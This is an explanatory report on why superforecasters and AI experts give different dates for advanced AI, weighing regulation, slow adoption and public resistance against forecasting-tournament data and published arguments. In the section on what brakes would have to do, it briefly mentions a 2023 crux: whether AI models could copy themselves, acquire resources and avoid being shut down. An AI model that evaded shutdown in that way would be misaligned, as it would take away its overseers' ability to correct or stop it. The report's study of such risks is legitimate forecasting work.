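# How much regulation, slow adoption and public resistance explain the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' timelines

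## Who the forecasters are, what the gap is and what counts as a brake

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. These forecasts differ by decades, and some of the difference is between superforecasters and AI experts. Superforecasters are generalists with top records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about world politics. Experts here are people whom researchers recruited for their knowledge of AI. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament expected advanced AI in 2060, while the median expert expected it in 2046. One explanation for this 14-year gap is that superforecasters expect regulation, slow adoption and public resistance to hold AI back more than experts do.

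In spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave the earlier date. Their median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at non-physical work, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These dates come from a different panel and use a different definition from the earlier pair, so they don't show that one group changed its mind. They are still hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that superforecasters always expect heavier brakes and that brakes always push dates back. If that were true, superforecasters would have given the later date in 2026 too, unless something else made their forecast earlier.

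The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran both exercises. In the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI. The second, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a recurring survey that began in June 2025.

### Superforecasters

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to become a superforecaster. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency. The others scored very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website whose operator adds the best performers to its list of superforecasters.

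*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with FRI's research director, who is himself a superforecaster. His examples of the questions behind these records include who would win an election abroad, what gold would cost, and whether protests would break out in a certain country. The same people stay accurate on questions like these from year to year, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

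Hadshar says there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical fields such as AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike those in past data. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 2060 arguably involves all three. Karger described choosing between superforecasters and AI experts as a bet on what sort of period this is. The superforecasters' record should count for a lot if AI is one more topic on which careful generalists can find the right base rate, but the experts have the better claim if AI is changing so fast that only people working at the frontier can follow it.

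Superforecasters have not so far proved more accurate than experts on AI. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, but those questions also covered pandemics, climate and nuclear war. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at AI alone over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI systems now probably match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so superforecasters are no longer clearly the best forecasters available.

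### Experts

Unlike superforecasters, experts aren't defined by a test that anyone can look up. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "expert" is "a very amorphous concept". For the 2022 tournament, FRI wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts in which subject. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It leaned young and included people with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI.

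The tournament's results also use "expert" in two senses. On an AI question, "domain experts" are the AI specialists, while "all experts" adds specialists in nuclear war, biological risk and existential risk in general. Hadshar reports the larger group because there were so few AI specialists, nine of whom gave a date for advanced AI. Both groups gave 2046, which is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison based on nine specialists, or on about two dozen people many of whom study something other than AI, is weak evidence.

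LEAP drew up lists of candidates before inviting anyone, and it defines expertise more broadly. At the time of Murphy and colleagues' paper, LEAP's four expert communities included 61 computer scientists, 66 economists, 57 people from the AI industry and 96 from policy organisations. They found only small differences between the communities, rarely statistically significant, although the mix might be expected to matter for a question about brakes. An economist, for example, may know a lot about how firms adopt new technology but little about how to train a model.

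Most older surveys instead went to authors at the leading AI and computer science conferences. A survey of thousands of recent authors, reviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, produced a median of 2047 for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. LEAP's superforecasters gave the same year for AGI, but they are a different group and used a different definition. A date attributed to "experts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which experts were surveyed and what they were forecasting.

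### Medians and intervals

A forecaster's median date is the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle date when its members' dates are sorted. The timeline gap is the difference between two groups' medians for the same milestone, or between the probabilities they give of reaching it by a given year.

A 90% interval shows how unsure the forecasters are by giving the years by which they see a 5% and a 95% chance of the event. In 2022 the superforecasters' interval for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI specialists' ran from 2029 to 2100. The two groups' medians were 14 years apart, but both intervals were wide and each contained the other group's median.

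The 2026 medians of 2047 and 2050 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which they give it a 50% chance is somewhat later.

### Four kinds of brake

A non-technical brake is anything that slows AI other than technical difficulty. The explanation tested here involves four kinds. The first is regulation, such as a city requiring an operator to get a permit before its driverless taxis can carry passengers. A deliberate slowdown is a choice to go slower than one could, as when a laboratory waits three months for outsiders to test one model before it trains the next. Deployment friction is the ordinary slowness of organisations, as when a hospital buys software that can write discharge letters, then spends two years connecting it to patient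 records and retraining staff. Public resistance covers refusal and protest, such as residents opposing a data centre at a council meeting.

Wars and recessions could also slow AI. Hadshar's summary of the 2022 teams' reasons for later dates includes both, along with intentional slowdowns. Wars and recessions fall outside the four kinds because they are neither responses to AI nor part of adopting it. The teams also disagreed about the effect of war, since some thought it might start an arms race and speed AI up. It can also be hard to tell technical obstacles from non-technical ones. If a court stops companies from training on copyrighted books, a forecaster might write "not enough data", which sounds technical even though the cause is legal.

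For timelines, it is more useful to classify brakes by what they slow. A development brake, such as a legal limit on the size of training runs, slows the building of more capable AI. A deployment brake slows the use of existing AI, through licensing, liability or the slow reorganisation of firms. Regulation and public resistance can act as either kind of brake. Residents who block a data centre may deprive developers of computing power, while passengers who refuse to ride in driverless taxis slow deployment without directly slowing research.

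### Two kinds of milestone

Whether a deployment brake affects a forecast date depends on the type of milestone. A capability milestone depends on what an AI system can do when tested, while an impact milestone depends on what AI has changed in the world, such as economic growth or the share of work that AI does.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a system in 2040 that drafts contracts and prepares accounts better than nearly all professionals. Without new rules, law and accounting firms would hand over half of this work by 2043. But legislators require a qualified person to redo every document by hand until 2050, so the firms don't reach the halfway mark until 2053. The rule delays the impact milestone by ten years but leaves the capability milestone at 2040, because the system could already do the work. Two forecasters who disagreed about whether the rule would pass could therefore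 be ten years apart on impact and still give the same date for capability. If legislators had instead limited training runs and delayed the system itself until 2045, both milestones would have come later.

The 2022 date is for a capability milestone, when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Developers had to train and test the system and the public had to know of it, but nobody had to buy it. So a forecaster who expected ten years of licensing disputes after the system appeared would have had no reason to give a later date.

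The 2026 definition combines a capability test with other conditions. The AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and the milestone counts as reached only once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists. A law that kept a finished system off the market could delay that date. The 2026 milestone is therefore more exposed to deployment brakes than the 2022 one, yet superforecasters gave it the earlier date.

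The tournament also had an impact milestone, defined as world output exceeding its previous annual peak by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. AI specialists gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters a little under 3%. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters may expect the world to absorb AI gradually and under regulation, which would attribute the gap to deployment brakes. However, the 25% came from only five specialists. In a follow-up survey without rewards for accuracy, most of the gap disappeared, with 23 specialists giving a median of 5% and superforecasters 3%.

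### What brakes would have to do to explain the gap

Three things must hold for brakes to explain a timeline gap:

- The two groups give brakes different weights, because they disagree about how likely a brake is or how long a delay it would cause.
- Those weights affect the date that the question asks about.
- The effect is large enough to account for the gap.

Some evidence suggests that the two groups weigh these brakes differently. Karger said that the tournament's participants disagreed far more about whether regulators would intervene than about AI progress, though he was summing up debates about risk as well as dates. In 2023 FRI also ran a smaller debate between 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about it. The sceptics saw a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, because of coordinated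 decisions or prohibitive costs, while the worried group saw a 4% chance.

That disagreement is about deployment, so it need not affect forecasts of when a capability will exist. The same two groups gave nearly equal probabilities that powerful AI would exist by 2100, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried, though their median years could still differ. A disagreement about brakes would also have to be large enough to explain the 14-year gap. Suppose superforecasters saw a 50% chance of a ten-year halt to AI development and experts saw a 10% chance. The average delay would be five years for superforecasters and one year for experts, so the four-year difference would leave ten of the 14 years unexplained.

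Forecasters' written reasons, known as rationales, can show that they thought about regulation but rarely show how much their dates depend on it. To find that out, researchers look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. For example, "Will the United States limit the size of training runs by 2030?" is a crux for a forecaster who would move their date from 2045 to 2055 if the answer were yes. A crux is convergent if learning the answer should, on average, bring two people's forecasts closer together.

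In the 2023 debate, the crux expected to bring the two groups closest together was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 1%, and a no would lower the worried group's estimate. The groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even the best of the roughly 40 cruxes was expected to close only about one point of that gap.

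## Whether slow adoption and regulation can delay the arrival of advanced AI

Regulation, slow adoption and public resistance can explain why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about when AI will reach certain capabilities only if they slow the development of AI as well as its use. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that hospitals, courts and large firms adopt new technology slowly, but they disagree about whether this also slows the companies that develop AI.

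### Dates for building AI and dates for using it

Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, made an early case for long timelines. He argued that most technologies take decades after they are developed to have wide effects. He also thought that people were overestimating how general AI was, as people in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what would follow from solving chess. He expected regulation to slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power.

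Only the point about generality concerns technical difficulty. Slow adoption and heavy regulation would come after someone first develops advanced AI, so a critic can accept that both will happen without changing their forecast of that date. The answer in Barnett's defence is that people can still intervene until AI has widespread effects, so the date of those effects matters more for decisions. That is a good reason to forecast when AI will have widespread effects, but the objection still holds for forecasts of when it will first be developed.

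Other critics doubted that adoption would be slow, because AI that could do a whole job would be less like a new machine, which people have to learn to use, than like a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work within weeks. Barnett replied that employers would also have to believe that the AI could do the job. People know far less about how reliable AI will be than about how reliable other people are, so a large company might refuse to appoint an AI chief executive even if it was better than the human one. Another critic agreed that forecasts should account for all of Barnett's points, but thought they would add about five years to a timeline and couldn't extend it to 50 years.

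Barnett later dropped parts of his argument about generality and shortened his timeline, partly because AI had progressed faster than he expected, but he still thought forecasters underrated regulation. He later expected AI to transform the economy within 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. A forecaster can evidently take regulation seriously and still give a fairly early date.

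Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that society held back. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett pointed out that US nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990 even though new plants are legal, partly because regulators could keep tightening restrictions. *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril* describes an executive at Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, who did not know that his industry was at its peak when he spoke to the *New York Times*. The industry had thought it faced only technological barriers.

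But reactors already worked when opposition and regulation limited their construction, so this history is better evidence for delays to impact than for delays to capability. Some of Barnett's critics also blamed the high cost of nuclear power and doubted that lighter regulation would have made it competitive.

### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed argument that adoption will be slow in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their account, a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes society, and something limits the speed of each stage. The table is based on Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*.

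| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the tool | Capable models are still unreliable, and the last steps to a product are hard |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
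| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A capability milestone depends mostly on methods and sometimes on products, while an impact milestone depends on every row of the table. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that capability and adoption advance at different speeds because adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and how soon organisations find new business models.

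The limits on adoption are tightest where errors can do serious harm. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more ambitious tool, which the hospital software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that safety concerns, often backed by regulators, would keep adoption slow in high-stakes work.

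Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, that they expect slow and gradual impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They added that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. A superforecaster who agreed with them could still expect an AI system to pass the 2022 tournament's tests within a few years.

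### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its other systems and train its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of that. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

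Narayanan and Kapoor objected that citing such figures confuses access with real change. Another survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan noted that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are too old to describe AI use now. The two sides would also disagree about newer ones, because one side counts users and the other looks at how much their work has changed.

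When advanced capabilities arrive depends more on who adopts AI. AI Futures Project singled out AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. It considered laboratories the most important because they face little regulation, know how to use AI and can apply it to their own research. Writing in 2025, the group expected this to start a loop of self-improvement sometime in the next two to ten years. It accepted that AI would face more barriers in industry, where companies might need robots and refitted factories.

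In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar point. Cotra argued that the most conservative employers determine when AI has replaced people in every job, but not where it first has explosive effects. Cotra expected those effects to begin inside AI companies. Narayanan predicted that the rest of the world would change gradually whatever happened inside those companies. Both could be right, since Cotra was talking mainly about AI's capabilities and Narayanan about its effects on the world.

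### Alexander's estimate of the delay

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated when AGI will arrive and how long its adoption will then take. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of being less than three years and a 50% chance of being less than ten.

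Alexander compared AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and it could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting to a firm's systems and training the staff. But he called regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap, and it accounted for almost all of the probability he put on a gap of more than ten years. He therefore saw close to an even chance that regulation would hold back the use of AI for over a decade.

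Alexander still expected AGI by 2034. His reasons for a later date were technical, such as a shortage of computing power or AI's difficulty in learning continuously. He also saw a 50% chance that AI would surpass top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. His median for the diffusion gap was ten years, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists before ordinary AGI has finished spreading.

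His main reason for thinking that regulation would give way was that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. He argued that AI could start in jobs that need no government approval, and that its record there would help it win approval elsewhere. But Waymo is a single case, and doctors and lawyers may be better placed than taxi drivers to defend the rules that protect their work.

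### How slow deployment could slow development

Slower use of AI could delay the development of better AI by leaving developers with less of the money, data and computing power they need.

Sales help to pay for training. Suppose a company would otherwise double its training budget every year, and its progress depends on that budget. A licensing rule that permanently halved the budget would put the company one year behind. A rule that stopped the budget from growing would do more damage, because the company would fall another year behind every year. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how much companies depend on their products. Cotra thought companies were doing just enough product work to keep investors excited for the next round of funding, whereas Narayanan thought they had been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. If Narayanan is right, slowing deployment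 would hurt developers more.

The argument about data matters most for capability dates because it is the only one in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the technology itself. Narayanan argued in a presentation that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". In their view, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Driverless cars are the main example. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software again. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* concludes that AI can progress only as fast as developers can deploy each generation and learn from it.

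AI Futures Project replied that AI might learn from much less data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so driving doesn't require decades of practice. Cotra suggested that AI could practise on games, code and simulations and carry the skill over to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his speed limit. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had produced mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

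Slow adoption and public resistance could also limit computing power. Companies build data centres partly to serve customers and can use many of the same chips for training, so weaker demand would leave them with fewer chips to train on. People who resent AI at work may oppose a data centre near their homes, or the power lines it needs. Alexander already expected a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and a lack of sites would make it worse.

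Governments could also restrict development directly. Barnett argued that they could easily control the factories that make advanced chips, since each one costs billions of dollars and is very hard to hide. He thought the 2020 lockdowns showed how quickly governments can impose sweeping rules when a threat seems large enough.

### Why development might continue anyway

A company can use AI for its own research without selling it to anyone. An AI system that writes training code doesn't need a hospital's approval or a client's trust. If AI can do much of the work of AI research, the company needs outside customers mainly for money, which investors or a government could provide instead.

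Slowing deployment might even speed up development. A company that couldn't sell an AI lawyer might move the staff and chips to research. Cotra worried that companies would do this even without regulation, neglecting products such as personal assistants that would be much easier to build once AI had improved. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning had to happen through deployment. He said he would change many of his views if AI companies were rapidly giving their own systems broad authority, such as to lead teams and move significant sums of money.

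Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that self-improvement would remove the other obstacles. They argued that an AI system can't get around a law or a slow institution by improving its own design, and gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. This argument is persuasive about AI's impact but weaker about its capabilities, because a laboratory can train and test a model without waiting for such institutions to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve self-improvement.

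Competition between countries could make both regulation and slow adoption less effective at delaying advanced AI. A country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, and would then have to relax its rules or accept decline. Barnett replied that if competition always defeated regulation, no country would overregulate anything, but countries do, partly because the cost falls on the regulated companies rather than the regulators. He also argued that Bertrand Russell had been wrong to predict that only a world government could stop countries from developing and using nuclear weapons.

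Alexander was more doubtful about cooperation. He estimated that if the United States decided it wanted to pause AI and approached China to negotiate, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. This estimate does not cover a less well-designed slowdown or one that a single country imposed on itself.

### Timelines that assume no interruption

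Some forecasters deliberately leave out factors that could slow AI. Cotra built an influential model that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The model estimates when developers could train such AI, not when that growth would occur. In her original report, Cotra also said she hadn't tried to model outside events that might halt normal progress in AI research.

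In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Barnett asked in a comment whether these figures assumed no coordinated slowdown. He wrote that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all forecasts that assumed no slowdown would look bad in hindsight because they had left out one of the largest influences on the date. He didn't consider such forecasts misleading as long as the forecasters stated the assumption. Cotra's update mentioned possible regulation as a reason for longer timelines, so her figures may already have allowed for some of it.

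Forecasters have sensible reasons to leave regulation and other sources of delay out of their timelines. They can extrapolate the cost of chips or the size of training runs, but they have no comparable trend for legislation. Many also want to help governments decide whether to act, and for that decision governments need to know when AI would arrive if they did nothing.

Comparing dates that assume no interference with forecasts that allow for it can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both think AI would pass a certain test in 2046 if nothing interfered, and both expect regulation to delay it by 14 years. If the expert reports the date without interference and the superforecaster reports the date they actually expect, their answers will be 2046 and 2060. Those answers differ by as much as the two groups' forecasts did in the 2022 tournament,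 even though both people expect AI to pass the test in the same year.

Different definitions of AGI can move forecasts even further apart. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the conference authors whose median was 2047 gave a median of 2116 under another definition.

### Where each argument predicts a gap

If regulation, slow adoption and public resistance mainly delay the use of AI rather than its development, as Alexander's figures imply, two groups that give them different weight should disagree about economic growth and jobs but give similar dates for when AI will pass a test. If Narayanan is right that AI has to learn by doing, the groups should also disagree somewhat about capability. That disagreement should be largest for skills that need practice in the real world, where mistakes have serious consequences, such as driving or advising clients, and small for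 skills that developers can train in a laboratory.

Developers can train AI for every test in the 2022 milestone without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it, so slow adoption and regulation explain little of the 14-year gap.

Government limits on chips or training runs could produce such a gap if superforecasters thought them more likely than experts did. The gap should then shrink when both groups forecast on the assumption that governments impose no limits. But it should also shrink if the experts had left limits out of their original forecasts. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking the experts how likely limits are. Experts who expected fewer limits would give a lower probability than superforecasters, while experts who had left them out would give a similar one.

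## The 2022 tournament: arrival dates and written reasons

The 14-year gap between superforecasters' and experts' dates comes from the XPT, whose participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing. If superforecasters chose later dates because they expected regulation, slow adoption or public resistance, some sign of this should appear in the written reasons. Participants discussed regulation, but mostly when arguing about the dangers of AI rather than its arrival date.

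### How the tournament worked

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. These totals are probably swapped, because Hadshar also reports, in an article on the tournament's AI risk forecasts, that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe. The tournament began in June 2022, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

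In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. FRI combined these teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and they revised their forecasts again.
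4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made any final changes.

Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and Karger thought they had written more than five million words. Everyone had to forecast the main existential risks, but FRI required each person to answer only a random selection of the other questions, which is probably why only about 33 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI.

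FRI offered prizes to encourage participants to write rationales that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding the forecasts themselves was harder, since it may take decades to learn whether 2046 or 2060 was the better answer. Tetlock, a psychologist whose earlier research identified the first superforecasters, proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments when the events are too far off to score.

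FRI used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who expected advanced AI in 2040 could still score well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 2060.

A high score therefore means that a participant understood the others' opinions, which may or may not correlate with being right about AI. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their scores are not a strong reason to prefer their date.

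### When the two groups expected advanced AI

For the advanced AI question, participants forecast when a single system would meet the four criteria described earlier: the two-hour Turing test, the questions across many fields, the programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Participants also gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI existed. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

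| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI** | | | |
| Median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number of forecasters | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| **Bostrom affirms AGI** | | | |
| By 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number of forecasters | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

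The groups disagreed most about the middle of the century. Experts thought it more than twice as likely as superforecasters did that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, but both groups thought he probably would by 2100. Superforecasters mostly expected AGI to come later, rather than never. Regulation, slow adoption or public resistance could cause such a delay, but so could a technical problem that takes decades to solve. If one of those three explains the later forecasts, it probably does so by slowing development rather than use, because Bostrom could affirm that AGI existed before any company had bought it.

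The figures for AI specialists are fragile. The 9% for 2030 is the median of five people's answers, and one of them changing their mind could have moved it a long way. The spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of specialists' dates rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the specialists' spread roughly tripled, which can easily happen in a group of five.

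Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views during four months of discussion. This finding concerns threats to humanity, not AI timelines specifically. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on distant questions, where there was little risk of an embarrassing result.

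### The follow-up survey

FRI surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. This time they worked alone, with no reward for accuracy, but far more of them answered the questions about AI timelines. The respondents included 78 superforecasters and up to 59 experts, 23 of whom were AI specialists.

In this survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a similar extent. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, compared with 25% for all experts and 20% for AI specialists. FRI also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as a jump of more than 15% in world output, an event the tournament had also covered. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, all experts 16% and AI specialists 15%.

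The superforecasters who answered this survey had given 2060 as their median date for advanced AI. They evidently thought that ten years after a system passed the tournament's four tests, AI would probably still be unable to replace human workers cheaply. Some may have been thinking of regulation or slow adoption, but there is also a simple technical explanation. A system that can hold a conversation, answer questions, write short programs and learn a video game may still be unable to run a building site or manage a hospital ward.

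Barriers to deployment seem more likely to explain the answers about growth. Superforecasters thought growth above 15% was much less likely than AGI, while the experts' probabilities for the two were closer together. Superforecasters might have expected laws and slow-moving firms to keep AGI from raising growth that much. But they might also have doubted that any technology could make the world economy grow that fast, even without regulation.

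The experts' answers about growth were also inconsistent. When FRI asked all experts about the same rate of growth by 2100, without calling it transformative AI, their median was 10%, lower than the 16% they had given for 2070. It should have been at least as high, because any growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. AI specialists gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake, but their two answers differed by less than one percentage point.

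The label may explain the difference. People who read "transformative AI" may have imagined a powerful machine and judged how likely it was, while people who read only about output may have thought of past growth rates, which have never come close to 15% for the whole world. AI specialists were about 11 percentage points above superforecasters on one version of the question and two points above them on the other, so the survey doesn't reliably show how much the groups disagreed about AI's economic effects.

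Forecasters also sounded more confident when they didn't have to give a probability. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%.

The tournament's experts didn't expect AI especially early by the standards of their field either. Hadshar cites three surveys of AI researchers from 2017 to 2019, with median dates between 2060 and 2068 for AI that outperforms people at every task. In the follow-up survey, the tournament's AI specialists gave only a 20% chance that AGI, under a fairly similar definition, would arrive by 2070. Whether superforecasters expected AI later than experts did therefore depends on which experts and which milestone are used.

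### Reasons for later dates

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants discussed each question in writing within their teams, each team wrote a rationale summarising its discussion, and FRI staff then summarised the rationales from all the teams. The published list contains 15 reasons for expecting advanced AI later, counting every sub-point separately, and 14 of them fit into four groups.

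| Kind of reason | Reasons on the list |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty (6) | Bigger models may not be enough without new breakthroughs; unforeseen obstacles; AI may struggle to generalise; the last stretch may be the hardest; too little training data; current trends may be unsustainable |
| Deliberate slowdown (1) | People may slow AI down intentionally |
| Other outside events (4) | War; recession; a catastrophe with another cause; attacks on AI systems |
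| Distrust of predictions (3) | AI forecasts have a poor record; the futurist Ray Kurzweil made wrong predictions; forecasts on the public website Metaculus are too optimistic |

The remaining reason is that people may be living in a simulation that prevents them from building AGI.

Technical difficulty is the largest group of reasons, making up more than half of the text Hadshar quotes from the teams in support of later dates. Several teams doubted that developers could reach AGI by making existing models larger. One team expected it to be especially hard to build a single system that could do all four required tasks. Another replied that Gato, a DeepMind system that could already do many different tasks, showed that it was possible.

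The group also includes limits on funding. One team calculated that if spending on the largest training run kept growing at its earlier rate, a single run would cost about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. A funding limit isn't strictly a technical problem, but it isn't regulation, slow adoption or public resistance either.

Hadshar supports the entry on deliberate slowdown with two quotations. A team forecasting how much computing power developers would use in the largest AI experiment mentioned "Possible legislation or pushback against AI if fears mount about possible threat to humanity," which covers both regulation and public resistance. Only the second quotation comes from the question about when advanced AI would arrive. That team considered the possibility of "intentionally slowing down progress" as one factor that could make the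 date later, but didn't say how likely a slowdown was or how long it would last.

Public resistance also appears in the entry on attacks. One team thought AI systems would have many weaknesses for enemies to exploit, and listed protesters among the likely attackers, along with hostile states, criminals and people who wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

None of the 15 reasons is about firms being slow to adopt AI or needing licences to use it. One team used driverless cars to argue that the last 10% of a technical problem can take most of the work, whereas Narayanan used them as an example of how slow deployment can hold back a technology. The same team cited Narayanan and Kapoor, three years before "AI as Normal Technology", for the view that AI systems were still highly specialised and that expectations of them were too high.

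Slow adoption had almost no bearing on the question, so we can infer little from its absence in the written reasons about how much of it superforecasters expected. But a team that took limits on training runs seriously had good reason to write about them.

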